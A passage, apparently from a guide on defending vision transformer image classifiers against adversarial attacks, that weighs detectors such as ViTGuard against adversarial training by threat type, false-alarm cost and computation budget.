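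| Patch attacks are the main threat | Detector designed for patches, after an adaptive test | Training on faint L∞ noise gives little protection |
| Attacks are very rare and cause little harm | Neither | False alarms or lost accuracy cost more than the attacks |

An operator with an ordinary ViT can also use a detector only to log suspicious images for staff to sample later. False alarms would then take up storage and some staff time but wouldn't block correct answers. Logging wouldn't stop the first attack, but it could reveal a campaign and provide an estimate of the attack rate needed for the break-even calculation. The estimate would be too low if attackers had learned to evade the detector, so the operator would also need to check some unflagged images.

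Adversarial training's extra computation is done once, so it suits services that handle many images. A small organisation that classifies only a few thousand images a day may use less computation by running ViTGuard, which adds milliseconds per image, than by training a robust model.
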